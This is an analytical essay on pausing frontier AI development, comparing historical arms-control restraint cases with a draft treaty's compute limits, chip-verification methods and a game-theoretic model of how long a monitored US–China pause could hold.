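Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. The United States did not join, but Gorbachev extended the halt several times.

The Reagan administration replied that the Soviet Union had just completed a busy series of tests, while the United States still needed to check its weapons and develop new ones. It also doubted that it could verify a ban, and invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada instead. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the Soviet halt. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year.

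The United States did not halt its nuclear tests in response to Gorbachev's 18-month moratorium, but the period produced progress on verification. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists from a private group install seismometers near its main test site. Two years later the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 they ratified two older treaties that limited the size of underground tests.

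Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year halt to nuclear testing. This time the US Congress ordered a nine-month suspension, which began a year later. The Cold War had ended, while the weapon and the Soviet offer were much the same as in 1985 and instruments for detecting tests had improved only gradually.

### The freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, a mass movement in the United States campaigned for a mutual, verifiable nuclear freeze, so that neither side would have to stop first. The arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote its founding appeal in 1980, calling on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that year voters approved the freeze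 in most of the states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one.

President Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage. The Soviet Union had deployed new intermediate-range SS-20 missiles that could reach Western Europe, and a freeze would have let it keep them while blocking the American missiles that NATO planned to deploy in response. Reagan also argued that a freeze would give Moscow less reason to accept reductions.

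Supporters answered that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, and that the next generation of accurate missiles would make both sides more afraid of a first strike. Both arguments were reasonable, because the balance depended on which weapons one counted. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles partly supports Reagan's view, since NATO deployed its missiles and then traded them away. But Gorbachev had come to power in the meantime and changed Soviet policy, so nobody can tell how much the deployment contributed.

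Beijing could repeat Reagan's objection almost word for word if Washington proposed an AI freeze at current levels.

### The 1991 initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, but most of the American steps did not depend on the Soviet response. Gorbachev announced broadly matching measures eight days later, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads, far faster than they could have negotiated a treaty.

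These weapons had lost much of their purpose. Many of the American ones were in Germany to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance that had dissolved in July. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, both governments also feared that somebody might seize Soviet warheads as the country broke apart. Gorbachev therefore already had reason to remove his weapons, and Bush made it easier for him to do so.

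The initiatives included no inspections. Years later, American officials complained that Russia had not kept all its promises and that they had no way to check. The lack of inspections was tolerable because a few hundred hidden artillery shells would not have changed the balance between two countries with thousands of long-range warheads.

### Anti-satellite missile tests

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In April 2022, the United States unconditionally pledged not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. It gave up little, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite. It also depends on satellites more than any other country, so debris threatens it more.

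Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and others made the same pledge, and by the end of 2023 more than 30 countries had joined. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the idea by 155 votes to nine. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Those three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite in such a test, and none of them had made the pledge by the end of 2023. Russia and China objected that the pledge left countries free to develop and keep the weapons.

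The pledge may still help to make such tests less acceptable. But most of the countries that joined it had never carried out such a test, which limits its effect as a restraint on rivals.

### Why some steps brought a response

| Case | Condition | What the rival did | Could it see compliance from abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Advisers disagreed | It never received an offer | Probably, once a country tested |
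| US test halt, 1958 | No Soviet tests | Stopped within days, resumed in 1961 | Yes, except for small underground tests |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | None | Signed a ban and cheated | Hardly |
| Freeze campaign, 1980s | Soviet participation | No agreement followed | Partly |
| Soviet test halt, 1985 | US participation, though Gorbachev extended it without that | Kept testing | Yes, except for small tests |
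| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Mostly none | Matched it in eight days | Partly |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | None | Russia and China refused, allies joined | Yes |

Low military value explains why a country is willing to go first better than it explains why a rival follows. The United States gave up little when it renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destructive anti-satellite missile tests in 2022, but the Soviet Union still wanted biological weapons, and Russia and China still wanted to keep their options in space. In 1991 the Soviet Union reciprocated US cuts to tactical nuclear weapons, which had lost value for both sides. A country choosing a first step should therefore consider what its rival could comfortably give up.

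States did not join a pause merely because they could see that a rival had stopped. The United States could see that Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but it kept testing. Being able to see a rival's activity mattered more once both sides had promised to stop, because it limited how far either could cheat unnoticed. In 1961 the Soviet Union could prepare for nuclear tests in secret, but it could not hide the tests themselves if it held them in the atmosphere. It did, however, hide a large biological weapons programme for many years.

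A reversible step is easier to take but gives a rival less reason to be impressed. This was especially true of nuclear test halts, since a country can stop just after finishing a series and lose almost nothing for months. Eisenhower suspected the Soviet Union of doing this in 1958, and Reagan's officials made the same complaint in 1985. An AI company that paused just after releasing a new model would invite the same suspicion. But reversibility also helped Eisenhower, who could overlook the Soviet tests of November 1958 because he was free to resume his own.

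Political relations seem to have mattered most. The closest to a controlled comparison is Gorbachev's two halts to nuclear testing, in 1985 and 1991. Washington responded only to the second, after the Cold War had ended. Governments friendly to the United States also made most of the early pledges on anti-satellite tests. But good relations are not necessary, since the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium began when they were poor.

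Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, particularly when the same two countries appear in almost all of them. These are also the famous cases, and historians may have missed small acts of restraint that a rival quietly matched or ignored. A matching step doesn't prove that the first one caused it, since the Soviet Union had its own reasons to withdraw warheads in 1991.

It is reassuring that no country that stopped first suffered a decisive defeat because of it. But governments chose steps whose risks they could accept. None voluntarily gave up a technology that it expected to decide the contest, so these cases are not evidence that doing so would be safe.

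### Where AI differs

The weapons that countries gave up had few civilian uses. Frontier AI earns money and may speed up research in medicine and engineering, so a government that pauses its development has to resist pressure from companies and customers as well as the military.

A country that pauses AI development may also have much less time to recover than the United States in York's scenario. Even in his worst case, the United States would have had more than two years between the Soviet warning test and the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, and several more years before the Soviet Union could build a large stockpile. An American pause might give China the lead within eight to twelve months, and a developer can deploy a finished model in weeks. There may also be no comparable warning, because training a model does not produce fallout or seismic waves.

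York's argument also relied on atomic bombs as a fallback, because they could deter an attack even by a country with stronger weapons. A country that paused AI development would still have its existing models and nuclear forces, but nobody knows whether a more advanced AI could defeat them.

A country whose own AI programme endangers it has a reason to stop that nuclear planners mostly lacked. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is the better precedent in this respect, because his reasons did not depend on Soviet behavior. But Nixon thought those weapons were of little use, while a government pausing AI would be giving up something it wanted very much.

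The timing of an AI pause is closest to that of the 1949 proposal, in which Fermi and Rabi wanted to stop the hydrogen bomb before anybody knew how to make it. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up weapons they already had and understood. Bundy believed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests could prevent the weapon only if it began before the first successful test. An AI pause could face a similar limit. Once one developer has trained a model with a dangerous capability, others know it is possible, and a thief may be able to copy the model.

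## What would a pause limit, and could each side check the other?

Before two countries can stop together, they have to agree which work stops and how each will know that the other has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes detailed terms for both. Any pause would have to settle the same points, but these terms are stricter than a short pause would need because they are meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

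### The terms of one draft treaty

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and update the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Other countries would join as ordinary parties. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but probably could not sign as a state. It might instead accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

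The draft limits training, chips and research:

- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.
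- Nobody may do research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to check.

People could keep using existing models, and developers could build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing disease. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology from the training limits.

A country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that somebody was building superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the data centers involved, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate.

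These powers are much weaker against the two leading countries than against anyone else. Because the council needs consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on what it was willing to do alone, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centers is hard to believe.

### How much training is 10²⁴ operations?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. The total is easy to work out:

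training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

An H100 chip running at half its top speed on low-precision numbers performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations, the level that needs approval, in about 7.3 days, and 10²⁴, the banned level, in about two years. A small laboratory could therefore reach the approval level on unmonitored chips, but would find it impractical to reach the banned one.

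Larger clusters get there much sooner. The last column gives the point at which the draft's authors expect inspectors to have registered every cluster of that size:

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

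Most clusters would come under monitoring at about the time they could first complete a banned run, but the largest sites could complete one before monitoring began. Colossus 2, with the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s, could in principle pass the limit in 11 minutes, so inspectors would have to be on site when the agreement took effect.

The limit is also low by current standards. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so no laboratory could legally repeat that run. The draft uses computing power as a stand-in for ability and allows for better algorithms, which will produce stronger models from runs of the same size.

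### Why a compute limit leads to a research limit

Under a cap on computing power, models would still improve through better algorithms and data. According to the *International Agreement*, the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as many operations today. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests that efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could reach the same level of ability with a hundredth of the operations after two years.

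Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. At the slower rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years, and eventually home computers would become dangerous.

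The draft therefore bans research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across many scattered sites, and more powerful AI chips. The draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Governments could also abuse the powers needed to enforce such a ban, for example to track or silence scientists they disliked.

The ban would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and the draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored.

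But ideas that work in a small experiment often fail in a large one, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code on monitored clusters and look for relevant new methods. A team that made a discovery in secret would then risk exposure if it used the largest data centers to exploit it.

Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. But even a tenth of the present effort could produce new methods, so the technical body would have to keep testing models and lower the limits if the models improved.

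### Six kinds of check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: confirming that a country's declared work obeys the rules, and confirming that the country is not doing other work in secret. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever job inspectors do worse, so excellent monitoring of known data centers achieves little if the country can hide others.

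| Check | What it can show | What it misses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a country admits to having | Whatever it leaves out | Yes |
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips match production and sales | Smuggled chips and sales with poor records | Partly |
| Data center inspections | How many chips are on site, and whether they are off | What running chips are doing, and unknown sites | Yes, if governments allow access |
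| Checks on running chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Chips at unknown sites, and well-disguised work | Mostly not |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects, even ones with few chips | Small, loyal teams | Yes |
| National intelligence | Large sites, purchases and sometimes plans | Small sites, and often what a site is used for | Yes, but results vary |

Declarations are useful mainly because the other side can check them against other evidence and find discrepancies. If a country declares 50,000 chips but sales records show 70,000, the other side can ask about the undeclared 20,000.

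*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on tracking chips, because advances in distributed training will let many scattered data centers work as one. Few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center.

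Chips that already exist are a bigger problem. The *International Agreement* estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, which also makes some chips of its own. Even 100,000 H100s, gathered in one place, could complete a banned training run in under three hours.

### What are the chips doing?

A pause would stop the training of new models but allow old ones to keep running. An inspector can count the chips in a data center by walking through it, but it is much harder to tell whether they are training a new model or running an old one.

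Training an AI model usually draws more power than running one, with large peaks when thousands of chips work in step, so a power meter can help distinguish them. IFP thinks telling the two apart may be trivial if nobody is hiding anything. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that researchers have not systematically tested such methods against operators who disguise their work.

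Inspectors could also ask the operator to log everything its chips do, then rerun a sample of the work to see whether the results match. If the log accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a violation. The accounting must be very precise, because a site with 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours, or about 4 percent of a month. A site with 100,000 needs only 0.4 percent of a month, so an operator that accounted for 99 percent of its chip time could still have broken the limit.

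Baker and colleagues have the easier goal of overseeing work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's limit. Their methods might therefore work for a pause on only the largest runs, but miss many of the smaller runs the draft would ban.

They consider three technical ways to monitor chips:

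- Security features inside the chips could record what they do. This could be the most precise method, but it requires each side to trust chips that the other side's companies may have designed. Insecure chips might need replacing.
- Devices on the network could intercept the data that chips send one another and compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centers.
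- Sensors could measure power use or other physical signals, while a separate, secure cluster reran samples of the declared work.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contributes to that work by proposing a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of what a known cluster had done, but would not help them find a hidden one.

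A simpler option is to restrict what the chips can do. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with connections between groups that are fast enough for answering questions but too slow for training. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would work much better against very large runs than against runs just above the draft's limit, because a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months.

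If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off. Inspectors can already check that chips are off, but people would lose the existing models that a pause is supposed to leave in use. Immature verification technology is therefore a stronger objection to a carefully targeted pause than to a crude one that switches chips off. IFP similarly argues that, without better tools, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

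### People who might talk

A secret project needs people to build the data center, install the chips and run the experiments, and any of them might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers and their families and offer them asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers and compare their accounts.

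Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to detect secret projects, and both are available now. Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would work for AI, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It might work less well in China, where an engineer who reported the government could face much harsher punishment than an American would.

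Automating AI research will weaken these methods. For now, a secret project needs both chips and skilled researchers. Once AI can do the research, a secret project may need only chips, and far fewer people will know enough to expose it. This is a reason to make an agreement early, even if the technical checks are unfinished.

When somebody reports a secret site, inspectors need to get in quickly. Under the draft, a country has to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, up to 20 times a year. But the council has to agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, although no country has ever requested one. An AI treaty that depended on surprise inspections would need a similar rule against refusal.

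### What can a country learn without its rival's consent?

Each H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. A site that large has substations, cooling equipment and waste heat that satellites can detect. The *International Agreement* predicts that intelligence agencies will be able to find data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100s. It says that detection is uncertain for sites with 1,000 and may be very hard for those with fewer than 100.

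Outsiders can also estimate a site's capacity, but only roughly. Epoch AI's highest plausible figure for the Horinger data center, for example, was almost four times its lowest. A country could hide a great deal of computing power within that range.

Satellite images can't show whether a site is training a model or running one. A government would need informants, intercepted communications or access to the rival's computers to find out. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to collect more information on Chinese regulators, AI labs and chip companies, and to put their China technology analysts in one organization. It argues this would be especially important if countries made a deal before better technology was ready.

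Evidence from spying is hard to use in public. A government with a source inside a Chinese lab may not want to expose the source to prove an accusation, and other countries may not believe the accusation without proof. Spying on labs could also look like an attempt to steal their models.

Even satellite monitoring works better with some cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in several treaties not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and the draft includes similar promises. Without its rival's consent, a country could probably tell whether the rival had built an enormous new data center, but it would struggle to tell whether training had stopped in the existing ones.

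### Finding a violation in time

No set of checks will find every violation, and arms-control agreements have not required one that would. Verification is adequate if it would reveal a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator any advantage. Paul Nitze, who had opposed delaying the hydrogen bomb test in 1952, used much the same standard in 1988 to defend the treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

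For a pause, a violation is significant if it could produce a model that changes the balance between the two countries. A secret run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would break the draft treaty, but the model would probably be weaker than those already in use. Suppose a decisive new model needed 10²⁷ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take 32 years to train it, so the other side could safely miss a cluster that small. A cluster of 10,000 would take three years, and one of 100,000 would take about four months. If the other side needed two months to detect the largest cluster and another month to respond, it would have just enough time.

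This changes quickly if algorithms improve. If the computing power needed falls by two thirds each year, then after one year of the pause the cluster of 10,000 would need only a year, and after two years it would need about four months. If the computing power needed falls tenfold each year, the cluster would need four months after one year of the pause. Limits on research therefore slow progress and also preserve the time that verification depends on.

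Declared sites can be more dangerous than hidden ones because their owners have already installed the chips. At the same efficiency, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁷ operations in about eight days. Monthly visits could miss this entirely, so inspectors or reliable monitoring equipment would have to be on site permanently.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If four independent methods each had a 30 percent chance of revealing a secret project in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 76 percent. That is above the 59 percent at which complying became the better choice in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. But methods are rarely fully independent. If a project's team is small and loyal, for example, interviews, whistleblowers and informants are all less likely to expose it.

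### What inspectors could steal

A thorough inspection could expose model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. To reduce that risk, the draft treaty would bar inspectors from taking storage devices or data away from a training site, require both countries to approve the members of a surprise inspection team, and allow sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors.

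It does less to protect the information afterwards. The technical body would have to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, so that each could judge the evidence for itself. This gives up the protection that a neutral inspector would provide by reporting only whether each country is complying.

Technology might reduce this conflict. One idea is a secure data center that both countries trust, where inspectors could rerun samples of work without seeing the code. Another is an AI inspector that examines confidential material, reports only whether the country has broken the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. A country might try to manipulate the inspector, so IFP recommends using several methods and comparing their results.

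Monitoring equipment can also create new ways to break into a data center. IFP would therefore build separate prototypes, one for a fully verifiable data center and one for a data center designed to protect models from the most capable spies. A country that wanted both verifiability and that level of security at the same site would have to compromise.

### Building the tools

Few people are working on AI verification. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers, and IFP puts the number of people on the technical side at barely 50 worldwide, even by some optimistic measures. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research. According to the draft treaty, ideal security features for chips would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to install.

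IFP's 2026 report does not call for a pause, but it recommends that the United States develop the means to check one:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would lead a consortium with industry to set goals, fund teams and build prototypes.
- The consortium would give researchers access to advanced hardware. A single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.
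- It would run prize competitions and build a pilot data center to show that the tools work together at a reasonable price.
- The defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would start their own research programmes.
- Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign computing power and learn how it is used.
- American diplomats would discuss with China which verification tools the two countries might use.

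The most ambitious competition would give each team its own cluster and have the teams sign mock agreements. Teams could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. This would address the largest gap in the evidence, which is how well the tools work against people trying to defeat them. IFP accepts that no competition could match the effort a major government might make.

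Researchers have begun testing verification methods on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, measured the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip to check what its operator said it was doing. Inspectors could use such sensors to learn something about a chip's work without seeing its code or data. But to verify a treaty, the sensors would have to work across data centers with tens of thousands of chips, whose owners might have months to prepare a deception.

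American involvement could make China doubt any tool this work produces. IFP would ideally have other governments join or at least observe the research, but it prioritizes speed. That may be reasonable for a first prototype. But before either country relied on the equipment to verify a pause, its own engineers would have to be able to take it apart.

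## How long would a mutual pause hold, and how should it end?

A pause lasts only while each country wants it to continue, so inspections alone cannot sustain it. Inspections cost money, and a government will pay for them only while the pause is worth more to it than racing. Gan combines these conditions in a game between a leading and a following country, and finds that they become harder to meet the longer a pause lasts.

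### A game in which monitoring has a price

Each country in the game values its survival at 1 and full control over the results of advanced AI at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and they give four payoffs:

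| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. With monitoring, the game has more steps:

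1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
3. Each country then pauses or secretly advances.
4. If one advances, monitoring may expose it while its rival still has time to respond.
5. The rival then chooses whether to restart its own programme or keep waiting.

Monitoring deters cheating only if the rival really would restart. In this example it would, because restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Compared with waiting, restarting recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but subtracts 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for extra danger to the country's survival.

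### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a breakout in progress, and let *w* be the response window in months. Monitoring has to be frequent enough to make cheating unattractive but cheap enough for both countries to accept:

1. A breakout stays hidden for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*).
2. The cheat gets 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if its rival finds out, so it can expect 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*).
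3. Complying brings 2.5. Cheating is no better than complying if e^(−*mw*) is at most 1.5/2.2, which means that *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The lower limit on *m* is therefore 0.383/*w*.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A country accepts it only if 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1.0, so the upper limit on *m* is 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
5. Some level of monitoring satisfies both limits only if 0.383/*w* is no more than 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months long.

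At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has a 12-month window. With that window, deterrence requires an *m* of only 0.0319. At that rate, exposing a breakout would take 31 months on average, and the chance of exposing it within the window is 32 percent.

A breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The follower complies because the expected value of a breakout, with a 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0, is 2.5, which is no more than it gets by complying. If the follower wanted control slightly more than the leader believed, it would attempt a breakout and would probably succeed.

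A government whose country's safety depended on the pause would want a breakout to be less likely to succeed. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for (*m* = 0.0556), a breakout at the start would have a 51 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring as deterring a breakout does. That much monitoring would cost each country 5.2, but the pause is worth only 1.5 more to each than the race.

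Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid, because each does better by cheating if it expects the other to cheat. Monitoring makes a stable pause possible, but each country still has to expect the other to keep it.

### Why time runs out while the gap stays the same

During the pause, neither country's models improve, so the follower stays as far behind as when the pause began. But both countries keep adding chips, and in Gan's example computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats after a year, it starts from the same models but with four times as much computing power, so it needs less time to catch up.

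| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Lowest *m* that deters a breakout | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A shorter window requires more frequent monitoring, which costs more. After month 18.9, the window is below 6.89 months and the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The countries could still deter a breakout, but neither would pay for the monitoring needed to do so.

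A verification standard that works at first can therefore fail later. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year. If the follower breaks out in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
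|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal computing power | It never starts |

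With cheaper monitoring, the pause lasts almost until its planned end at month 36. A breakout started after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader resumed on schedule, so cheating would no longer bring the full reward.

In Gan's simulation, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe in a 36-month mutual pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional cut to the game lowers the risk from 10 to 6.8 percent when both countries pause, and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more to prevent it, and the necessary window falls to 5.44 months. This works only if checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

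The prospects for a pause between near-equals are poor. A follower that is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for a pause to be possible. Halving the cost of monitoring would make one possible, but by Gan's formula it would hold for only about five months. If the countries have equally good models as well as equal numbers of chips, any secret progress puts the cheating country ahead at once, so the pause depends on how large a lead would be decisive. No pause can start if six months is enough, but one can hold until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months.

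China may already be closer to the near-equal case than in Gan's main example. Its share of computing power suggested that it could catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months instead of 12. At that pace, Gan's pause would hold for only 2.5 to 8 months.

However, the game may exaggerate what a breakout achieves, because it treats the leader's position as lost as soon as the follower overtakes the frozen American models. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the leader, but the leader resumes development at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts, at month 39.6. A temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example to launch cyberattacks.

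The threat to restart also becomes less believable as the race becomes more dangerous. In Gan's simulation, a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure in the game. With a risk that high, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. If the race is much safer, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is hardly worthwhile. When Gan uses a 28 percent risk instead, the pause holds for only a few days.

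### What this means for Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced Plan A in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the group expects superintelligence in 2030 unless governments act, and wants to delay it to 2040. *AI 2040* has six authors, including former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The plan has two pauses. After the countries agree in 2029, they declare their chips and briefly halt new training runs while they negotiate the details. Development then resumes under a shared ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. Companies publish their research methods but not their model weights. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the countries pause again for about five years and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

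Five years is more than three times as long as the pause holds in Gan's main example, and none of the changes in the table would make it last that long. Even if monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold for only about three years, based on an extension of Gan's catch-up calculation. But the example does not fit Plan A exactly, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and Plan A's long pause begins at a much higher level of AI capability.

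That difference makes a breakout more dangerous. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes the scenario's estimate that, without a pause, AI would go from the level of top experts to superintelligence in only two months. With a two-month window and Gan's other numbers, monitoring would have to cost about 70 percent less for both countries to accept it. Plan A would also make the United States and China more alike, since they would share their methods and China would own more of the world's chips.

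Plan A would also help by making computing power grow more slowly during the long pause than Gan assumes. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, quotes growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, which means doubling every one to three years instead of every six months. At the faster rate, Gan's example would last roughly three years, and at the slower rate it could outlast a five-year pause.

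Monitoring would also be almost continuous. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said research centers would publish logs of their work in real time, so rival companies and governments could spot violations much faster than an auditor who visits once a month. A cheater would have to falsify the logs or use hidden chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

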